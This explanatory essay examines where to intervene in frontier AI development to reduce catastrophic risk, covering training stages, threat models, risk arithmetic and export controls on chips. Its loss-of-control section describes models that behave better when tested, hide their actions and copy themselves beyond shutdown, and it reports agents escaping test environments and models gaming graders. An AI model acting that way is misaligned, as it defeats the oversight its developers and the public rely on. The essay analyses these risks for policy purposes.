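# Where to Intervene in AI Development to Reduce the Risk of Catastrophe

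## How frontier AI is built and how it could lead to catastrophe

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. It can write computer code, answer scientific questions and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Examples at the end of 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 family. Some researchers, officials and company heads fear that such models, or their near successors, could contribute to disasters that kill very large numbers of people. Others think this fear is exaggerated. A small number of companies build these models in a fairly regular order of stages, and governments, companies and engineers can act at several of them. To judge where action would most reduce the probability of catastrophe, one needs to know how a model is built and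 by what steps it could do such harm.

The best-known measure of AI capability, from the testing organisation METR, is how long a human would need to do the tasks a model can finish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated it in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figure is about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models do much worse where the work calls for judgement. For example, AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that on real work inside those companies, models manage far shorter tasks than such charts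 suggest.

### The stages of a frontier model

Building frontier AI starts with compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train, run and experiment with models. Most compute comes from chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Chip makers can refuse a sale and governments can forbid exports, but chips are hard to recover once they have been delivered.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a frontier developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these processors working together for weeks or months. The processors are in data centres that the developer owns or rents from a specialised provider. The data centre's owner decides what runs there and can quickly stop it by cutting off a customer or the power. However, newer ways of spreading training across several sites have made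 many projects less dependent on large central facilities, according to the same report.

The next stage is pre-training, the first round of training, which uses a great deal of computing power. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the simple processing units in a network act on one another. Training software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The developer chooses the data and can remove passages containing dangerous knowledge beforehand. It can also stop the run or delete the result and lose only time and money, although building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are a file, which matters for every later stage because anyone with a copy can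 run and alter the model.

Post-training turns this raw model into something usable, in large part through reinforcement learning: the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether the answer is correct. Elsewhere the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to score well without doing what the developer wants. The blogger Zvi complained of this in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His impression, which is not a measurement, was that GPT-6.2 Astra was skilled at pleasing AI graders and prone to go beyond its assigned task. A developer that dislikes the result can return to an earlier saved copy and train again.

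Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The results help them decide whether to train the model further, hold it back, or add safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. For the most part, the developer chooses the tests and decides how to respond to the results. Good results are only limited reassurance, because performance in tests is a poor guide to behaviour in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use. At this stage the developer can still choose not to release the model, but someone could already steal its weights.

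Developers use a new model internally before they release it, and sometimes without ever releasing it, often for research on the next model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Outsiders see little of this internal use, and the developer makes decisions about it largely alone. A developer can shut down every copy of a model as long as they all run on machines it controls, but it cannot undo what the model has already done elsewhere. In 2026, for example, AI agents (models that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools) from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* recounts.

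The developer also chooses how to release a model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released one underlying model as two products in November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 for general customers, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, chiefly for organisations that pass a verification programme. Customers use both over the internet and never hold the weights, so Anthropic can tighten the terms or withdraw either product. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, loses this control because it cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and may run the model where nobody monitors it. Even if a developer keeps the weights private, other developers can train their own models on its model's answers, a technique known as distillation.

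After release, customers make many of the decisions. They connect the model to their own data and tools and give it tasks its developer never tried. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly frontier-model requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026. The developer of a closed model can still switch it off, but doing so becomes more disruptive as more firms build on it.

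When something goes wrong, the developer also has to act first, by blocking accounts, repairing safeguards or taking the model offline. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of experts recommended in November 2026 that California's officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act. The recommendation is not binding, and the state has no such power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order would also have physical limits, since the Californian drafters concede that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

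### What counts as a catastrophe

In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it. This includes extinction, but also a permanent dystopian society.

Legislators need a sharper line. California drew one in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which it enacted in September 2025 and which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "catastrophic risk" there is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including mere storage of it, will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

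- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Both conditions must hold under the statute, so a chemical or biological weapon is not enough by itself, although CalMatters summarises the definition as if it were. The legislators excluded risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from software combinations in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also limited the term "frontier model" to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including later rounds of training.

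Under this definition, 51 serious injuries would be enough for a catastrophe, which is a lower threshold than the word ordinarily implies. But the definition excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, and its exception for the federal government could exclude part of a seizure of power that officials carried out with the appearance of legal authority.

### Four threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could come to cause a given harm, naming who or what does each step.

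Misuse is the easiest route to catastrophe to picture. Someone who wants to kill could get access to a capable model through an account, a download or theft. They could then bypass its safeguards with prompts or remove them, and use the model for the expertise they lack in designing and producing a pathogen. If they obtained the materials, made the pathogen and released it, the outbreak could spread faster than public-health agencies could respond. Some groups have had the motive to do this. In 1995, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world, killed 13 people with a chemical weapon in the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, which AI assistants could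 increase by orders of magnitude.

Much of the argument depends on that proportionality, which holds only if a lack of know-how is what stops people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to judge how far material barriers still hold attackers back. Even so, several developers added extra safeguards to new models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

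AI could also help someone carry out a large cyberattack, which requires no laboratory. The attacker could use a model to find a flaw in software that a power grid, for example, depends on, write code to exploit it, and run the attack in many places at once. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

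Loss of control can happen without an attacker. In one scenario, training gives a model a tendency its developer did not intend, and evaluations miss it, perhaps because the model behaves better when tested. The developer then gives the model tools and wide permissions, in internal use or after release. The model acts against the developer's intentions, conceals this, and copies itself to outside machines or acquires money and human helpers. By the time people notice, they cannot shut down every copy. Behavior similar to the early steps is already common, such as models gaming graders, and the agents that left their test environments went somewhat further. Nobody has reported a case of the last step. The experts judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, but they drew on evidence from before December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since then.

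People who control a frontier model, or can take control of one, could use it to seize power. In one scenario, a small group, perhaps the heads of an AI company or of a security service, has a model that others cannot match. The group removes the model's safeguards or has it trained to obey only them. Thousands of copies then do work that would once have required willing soldiers, officials and informers. The group takes over and uses surveillance to keep anyone from reversing the takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues touch on this last step, in which censorship and mass surveillance make a concentration of power irreversible. The earlier steps rest more on reasoning than on evidence, but they are hard to dismiss because safeguards against outsiders do not stop people who have the authority to switch them off.

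Rivalry between companies or states mostly makes those three outcomes more likely. A developer that fears coming second shortens its testing, lets its models do more of its research unsupervised, or releases what it would have preferred to hold back, and its competitors do the same. If several groups could release the same dangerous ability, the least cautious may release it even if the others hold back. According to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, though the dates alone do not show that anyone skipped a test. Rivalry between states also creates a separate risk that governments will hand military decisions to AI systems and an accident will turn into war before a human can step in.

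Set side by side, the chains have five steps in common.

| Shared step | Misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power | What rivalry adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model with the dangerous ability | Expertise in biology or hacking | Ability to act alone and conceal it | Ability to replace many human helpers | The ability arrives sooner |
| The model gets the opening it needs | An account, a download or stolen weights | Tools and wide permissions | Control by the group | Hastier release, more attempts at theft |
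| Safeguards fail | The attacker evades or removes them | Tests and monitoring miss the behaviour | Insiders switch them off | Less time to test and repair |
| Outside defences fail | Suppliers or network operators do not block the attack | The model gains computers, money or helpers | Courts, army and officials do not resist | Governments distrust one another's warnings |
| Nobody stops the harm in time | The outbreak or outage outruns the response | Copies run beyond anyone's reach | No institution can undo the takeover | Nobody wants to be the first to shut down |

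Interventions in the top row apply to the most kinds of harm, because a model that is never trained cannot play a part in any of the chains, but they also give up the useful work the model could have done. Further down, the interventions become more specific to one kind of harm. A stockpile of vaccines, for example, could break the misuse chain at its last step but would not help against a coup.

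## What an intervention point is and what makes one strong

An intervention point is a part of the process leading to a possible catastrophe that someone could change. It may be an event, such as the release of a model, or a research group, a source of funding or a widely held belief. An intervention is an action someone takes at that point. For example, the decision to publish a model's weights is an intervention point, and possible interventions there include a law against publication, a tax on it and a campaign to shame the publishers.

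People often judge an intervention point together with the action proposed there. Someone who dislikes a proposed licensing law may conclude that governments should leave training runs alone, even if a better law was possible. Someone convinced that training runs matter may support any law about them, including one that makes things worse. Specialists also tend to favour their own intervention point. A person who works on chip exports usually chose that work because it seemed important and has spent less time on the alternatives.

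Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew the place and the action as different kinds of box. Their diagram shows how an AI much more intelligent than humans could take control. It is partly a fault tree, which puts the disaster at the top and, beneath it, the events that could combine to cause it. Six conditions must all hold:

- such an AI is possible;
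- people build a first version that can improve itself;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

If any condition is missing, this particular catastrophe does not happen. But the condition that such an AI is possible is not an intervention point, because nobody can change it.

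A chokepoint is a narrow place that nearly every route must pass through and that few people control, like a strait between two seas. Most intervention points are much wider. For example, opinions of AI research as a career are spread across thousands of students, but they still affect how many researchers AI companies can hire.

### Meadows's leverage points

In *Leverage Points*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows used a related term, "leverage points", for places in a company, a city or an economy where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". She got the idea of listing these places from a meeting in the early 1990s about the North American Free Trade Agreement, where she thought people were creating a huge new system with poor means of managing it. She ranked twelve kinds of place by their power to change a system. The table shows the ten from parameters,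 the weakest, up to goals, with AI examples that are not hers.

| Kind of place, weakest first | An example in AI |
|---|---|
| Parameters (the numbers in a system) | The amount of computation above which a law applies |
| Buffers | A stockpile of vaccines |
| Physical structure | Where the data centres are |
| Delays | The time between a model's first internal use and an outside test |
| Balancing feedback, which holds a system steady | Fines that rise with the harm a model does |
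| Reinforcing feedback, which speeds a system up | Models that help to build better models |
| Information flows | Public reports of accidents |
| Rules | Who may order a shutdown |
| Self-organisation | The ability to create new institutions |
| Goals | Whether companies aim above all to be first |

Above goals she placed the shared assumptions behind them and, at the very top, the ability to step outside any one set of assumptions.

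When a factory pollutes a lake, the town can argue for years about the permitted concentration of a chemical, which is a parameter, with little effect on the factory. If the factory has to pay according to how dirty the lake is, it has a continuing reason to clean up. If the town decides the lake should be a nature reserve, the limits, the monitoring and the penalties all change. *Five Ps* (2022) adapts Meadows's ranking to AI and argues that engineering fixes do little to make developers question what a system is for.

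That complaint is relevant to catastrophe because a company whose main goal is to be first may treat a legal threshold as an obstacle and build a model that falls just below it. Meadows also thought that slowing a reinforcing loop usually works better than strengthening a balancing one. For AI, this suggests looking at what drives the speed of development as well as the tests meant to keep up with it. She warned, too, that people often find the right place to intervene and then push in the wrong direction.

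However, her order is a poor guide to which intervention would prevent the most catastrophes. She ranked places by their power to change how a whole system behaves, not by how much intervening there would reduce the chance of a terrible event in the next few years. A vaccine stockpile is near the bottom of her list, but it might stop an outbreak long before anyone could change the goals of several rival companies. Even a parameter, such as the threshold above which a rule applies to a model, can be decisive if it is set so high that it exempts the model that does the damage.

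### When every step must happen

Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, and each has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all five happening is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. If interventions cut the probability of each step to 0.8, it falls to about 0.33.

Taking the same total of 0.5 from a single step, instead of 0.1 from each of the five, leaves that step at 0.4 and the chain at 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or 0.26. This is better than spreading the cuts because barriers partly duplicate one another. At the start, cutting any step by 0.1 lowers the chain's probability by about 0.066. Once one step is down to 0.4, cutting any other step by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.029, because the larger cut already prevents most of the catastrophes that the smaller one would have prevented.

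Diminishing returns can favour spreading effort over many steps, even though the arithmetic alone does not. Most steps can happen in several ways: a thief might get a model's weights by bribing an employee, breaking into the network or copying a badly protected backup. The company can block the easiest way cheaply, but the last may be very expensive to block. Suppose a chain has five steps, each with a 0.9 chance of happening, and the first cut of 0.1 at any step takes one unit of effort and the second takes two. Using five units to make one cut at every step lowers the chance of the whole chain to 0.33. Using them to make two cuts at one step and one cut at each of two others lowers it only to 0.36. This is also a reason to look at neglected intervention points, where the easy first cuts may still be available.

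Uncertainty about which steps anyone can change is another reason to spread effort, though a weaker one than it seems. Suppose each step independently has an even chance of being impossible to change. Putting all the effort into one step either lowers the probability of catastrophe to 0.26 or leaves it at 0.59, for an average of 0.43. Spreading the effort evenly gives a slightly worse average of 0.44, though it reduces the chance of achieving nothing from one in two to one in 32. The advantage of spreading is that people can try a little at every step, see which ones respond and move their effort there, provided they have time.

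Steps also differ in how much the same cut is worth. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier claims were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand how power works: 65%.
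- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Systems that would not seek power against their designers' intentions are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

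The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Taking ten percentage points off one of the 40% claims would bring it below 4%, while taking ten points off the last claim would bring it only to 4.6%. The same cut lowers the product most when it is made to the least likely claim. Carlsmith called his numbers subjective and unstable. With low and high guesses for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

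Multiplying is only correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose there is an even chance that companies and governments are in an intense race. In a race, the developer skips an essential test with probability 0.5, and the government fails to step in with the same probability. Without a race, each probability is 0.1. Each failure therefore has an average probability of 0.3, and multiplying these averages gives 0.09. The correct probability of both failures is 0.13, because a race makes both more likely. Learning that the developer skipped the test makes a race more likely, which raises the probability that the government fails from 0.3 to 0.43. Safeguards that share a weakness tend to fail together for the same reason.

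The race is an intervention point here, although it is not one of the steps. Halving the chance of a race lowers the probability of both failures from 0.13 to 0.07.

Carlsmith noted two other ways in which long chains can mislead. People are reluctant to call any single step almost certain, so adding steps lowers the final probability. Anyone who never goes above 0.9 will give a ten-step story a probability of at most 0.35, even if it is nearly sure to happen. A catastrophe can also occur even if one of the listed steps doesn't, which is why he regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. But he did not think people should stop using steps, since a short argument can hide necessary conditions.

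### When there is more than one route

Suppose there are two independent routes to catastrophe, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The probability of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, so the probability of a catastrophe is 0.44. Halving the probability of the first route to 0.15 lowers the total to 0.32. The total falls by 0.12 rather than 0.15 because the second route still leads to catastrophe in some of the cases where the first no longer does.

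The gain may be smaller still if people respond to the intervention in ways that move the risk to another route, actor or country, which is called displacement. If half of the 0.15 removed from the first route moves to the second, the second rises to 0.275 and the total is 0.38, so half the benefit is lost. If all of it moves, the total is 0.45, slightly worse than doing nothing, because the two routes now overlap less.

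The best-known evidence of displacement comes from terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents but increased kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other complicated attacks, so the detectors did not change the number of incidents. The number of incidents does not show whether the replacements were as deadly.

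The evidence from ordinary crime is more hopeful. Criminologists reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations, and in 27% crime also fell where the project had not intervened. When displacement occurred, it usually cancelled only part of the gain. A group set on mass murder is probably more like the hijackers than like a thief who takes an easy opportunity, and if so, displacement is a bigger worry for misuse than these averages suggest. This worry doesn't apply to an accident caused by a software fault, because no one is looking for another way to cause it.

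Companies and governments adapt as well. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that businesses will find ways round regulations, states will extend their authority into neighbouring areas and AI systems will adapt to constraints. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators ask how a rule will change the behaviour of everyone involved, rather than focusing, as they mostly do now, on how risky a particular AI system is. Neither paper measures how much adaptation to expect, so any figure like the "half" in the example above is a guess without evidence about the particular case.

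Blocking one route to catastrophe sometimes does nothing about another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A perfectly aligned system could still help its owner do terrible things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to recovery from disaster. Its formula adds two probabilities. The first is the probability of an acute catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity does not recover. The second is the probability of reaching an equally bad end without an acute catastrophe, for instance through a gradual loss of human control over institutions. If an acute catastrophe has a probability of 0.1, the chance of not recovering is 0.4, and the gradual route adds 0.06, the total is 0.10. If better emergency planning then halves the chance of not recovering, the total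 falls to 0.08, a reduction of only a fifth.

Counting routes can mislead as much as counting steps. The essay *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of alternatives can make an event look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a probability of 0.05, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.40. An estimate of 0.05 would not seem high for any single route, but if the correct figure for each were 0.02, the combined probability would be only 0.18.

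### Seven tests of an intervention point

These calculations and cases suggest seven questions to ask about any intervention point.

1. Is the step necessary? A step that every route requires is worth more than one that only a single route requires. It is easy to overrate necessity by imagining only one way for the disaster to happen.

2. How far can anyone move it? A necessary step may be a fact of nature, or the people who control it may refuse to act. The size of the change also matters more than the number of people working on it, and the first improvements are usually the cheapest.

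3. Can anyone observe it? Among the interventions that Barrett and Baum considered are boards that review AI research before it goes ahead. Such a board would have to recognise which projects were dangerous, and it could miss secret ones altogether. Observation also allows people to find out whether an intervention is working.

4. Can people bypass it? A review board in one country has no power over research in another unless the countries agree a treaty. Attackers may change weapons, customers may change suppliers, and a developer that accepts costly safety measures may lose business to one that does not.

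5. Is there time? Barrett and Baum also considered improving human abilities, perhaps by connecting brains to computers, so that people could keep up with AI. The technology might arrive too late. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes how early, smaller failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, but rapid progress would leave less time for any of this.

6. Can people undo errors? A company that has delayed a release too cautiously can release the model next month. A company that has published the weights too early cannot get them back. When the evidence is poor, it makes sense to prefer the mistake that someone can correct.

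7. What harm does the intervention do? It may hold back useful work, give officials or companies dangerous powers, or create a new route to catastrophe. People with enhanced abilities, for example, might build unsafe AI themselves. Carlsmith suggests that the reaction to nuclear accidents may have done more harm than good by reducing the use of nuclear power.

An average of seven scores would be misleading. If people have no time to act at a point, it does not matter how well they can observe it. An intervention with a large effect on one route may also be a bad idea if it makes another route much more likely.

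### Many layers or one decisive action

Engineers protect a nuclear power plant with many barriers so that one failure does not become a disaster. Many people want to protect the world from AI in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces routes to harm for six kinds of catastrophe. It accepts the principle that whoever can avoid harm at the lowest cost should act, which points to developers and others early in the process. However, it concludes that managing risk there is necessary but not sufficient, because some dangers depend on how people later build applications and use them. Intervening at several steps also gives some protection if everyone has misjudged one of them.

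Other people think that layers of safeguards will only postpone the disaster. If good safeguards reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5% a year and it stayed there, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty years would be 64%. On this view, somebody has to end the dangerous period, and a collection of modest improvements might never do so. An action that would end it is usually called a "pivotal act". According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term dates from a 2015 article that reserved it for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the example of destroying all graphics processors, the kind of chip that most AI runs on.

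A single action of that size does badly on several of the tests. Whoever attempted it would need enormous power, other countries might see it as an act of war, and a mistake would be hard to undo. The plan also has no fallback if its one step turns out not to be movable. Critch agrees that humanity may need to change course, but argues in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many people and institutions could bring the change about together. This would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

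Yudkowsky replied to Critch that plans often sound less frightening because they are vague, and that nobody can tell whether an alternative is less frightening until someone spells it out. He is right that "many institutions will act" is not yet a plan. A plan has to specify which institutions will act, what each will do, and how the yearly risk will keep falling. However, his objection does not show that one actor must do everything. An international ban on training models above a certain capability could be as decisive as destroying the chips, and it would require governments to negotiate it, legislatures to pass laws, and inspectors to check the data centres. If some of these steps failed, people could see which ones and try again, provided the dangerous model did not yet exist.

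## Control of AI chips and computing capacity

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy and send abroad in minutes, whereas a chip is an object that can only be in one place. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued from this difference that compute is a particularly good intervention point. They gave four reasons:

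- People can detect it. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
- Those who control it can exclude others. A manufacturer can refuse to deliver a chip, but nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- People can measure it. Chips do a known number of calculations per second, so an owner can report the total and an inspector can check it.
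- Few companies make it. A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the circuits.

Governments could use these properties to find out who is building which AI systems, influence who can build them and when, and enforce rules. The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which of these policies would be desirable.

### How the four reasons have held up

The point about the few manufacturers has held up best. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global risks, the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the most advanced chip-making machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, US rules have also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.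 80,000 Hours also reports that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

But a ban on selling to China also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* in the Hindustan Times. If the training succeeds, it would show that Chinese chips can handle frontier training, but not that China can make enough of them.

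Keeping chips away from particular buyers has been harder than the 2024 argument suggests. One smuggling network replaced the labels on chips made by Nvidia, the leading designer, with those of an invented brand. It moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Chinese firms also bought more than a million graphics cards in 2026, most of them a gaming and design type that falls just under the legal limits. Renting chips was the largest channel. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

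Enforcement can still make a difference. 80,000 Hours recounts that when the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of those chips may have reached China another way or stayed in Malaysia for Chinese firms to rent, so the fall in imports may overstate Chinese firms' loss of compute.

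Existing methods have proved better at detecting data centres than at identifying who rents the compute inside them. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. Yet estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit of compute.) Developers can also now spread training over several sites, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted, which makes each site smaller and easier to overlook. They still need as many chips in total, and fast connections between them.

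Compute is as easy to measure as it was, but it is now a weaker guide to what a model can do. Based on compute alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind American ones, about twice the gap that tests show. Distillation from American models seems to account for much of the difference, and better design also helps. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports a claim by the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, that its GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion weights while using only 750 billion.

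### Measures in force and measures on paper

Export licensing is the most developed intervention in this area. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence and how readily to grant one. It has both tightened and loosened its policy. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. Applicants must certify, among other things, that the sale won't materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Those two conditions protect American buyers but don't restrict how the chips are used. The Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying.

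There are also checks on cloud customers. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The November 2026 rule made part of that warning a licence requirement.

Some rules based on the number of operations used to train a model are already in force. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training reaches 10^25. In January 2025 the US government also announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, which Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes. The government never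 enforced the requirement and has now repealed it.

Sastry and colleagues discussed a broader scheme in which both cloud providers and developers would report large training runs. If a developer didn't report a run, its cloud provider's report could still reveal it. Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, though. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 8 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 in three years and fall below California's threshold soon afterwards.

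Location checks on chips are still mainly a proposal. A trusted server would send the chip a message, and the chip would return a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer without extracting the key. Such a check could show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing. It would not prevent renting, because a chip in Johor can be rented out without leaving its declared location.

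Using chips to verify an international agreement is also still a proposal, and parts of it need basic research. Sastry and colleagues listed several components: an international registry of AI chips, monitoring that reveals the type of work a chip is doing without exposing the data, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and a requirement that several parties approve risky training runs.

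Inspectors could miss a few hundred chips without much danger of a secret frontier run, but they would have to find hidden stocks in the tens of thousands quickly. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second at a common level of precision. If chips achieve 40% of that in practice, 100,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, and 10,000 would take about ten months. Today's estimates of rented compute are uncertain by millions of chips, so a treaty would have to begin with a much better count.

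### The rule on rented compute

Companies in China could not buy the best American chips, but until recently they could rent them abroad. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called such rentals "perfectly legal", even when the chips were in data centres inside the United States. On 16 November 2026 the US government published a rule to stop most of these rentals, and it took effect three days later.

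The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These places include China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. If a data centre already has the chips and starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Centres that were serving them before the rule had 90 days to get one, and BIS guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

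"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). For Nvidia's newer B200, the number is 334. This limit is very low for training, since by the arithmetic above 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. It also covers companies that run existing models for many customers. BIS counts digitally linked data centres together, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by splitting one training run among several small sites unless the link goes undetected.

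Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The rule has two large exceptions: data centres inside the United States, and compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people.

The rest of the rule covers other ways of getting chips. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the shipment. BIS also made it harder for Chinese firms to have foreign factories make the chips they design.

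The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it regulate such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to be claiming wider authority than before. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite the earlier advice.

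### From rented chips to months of delay

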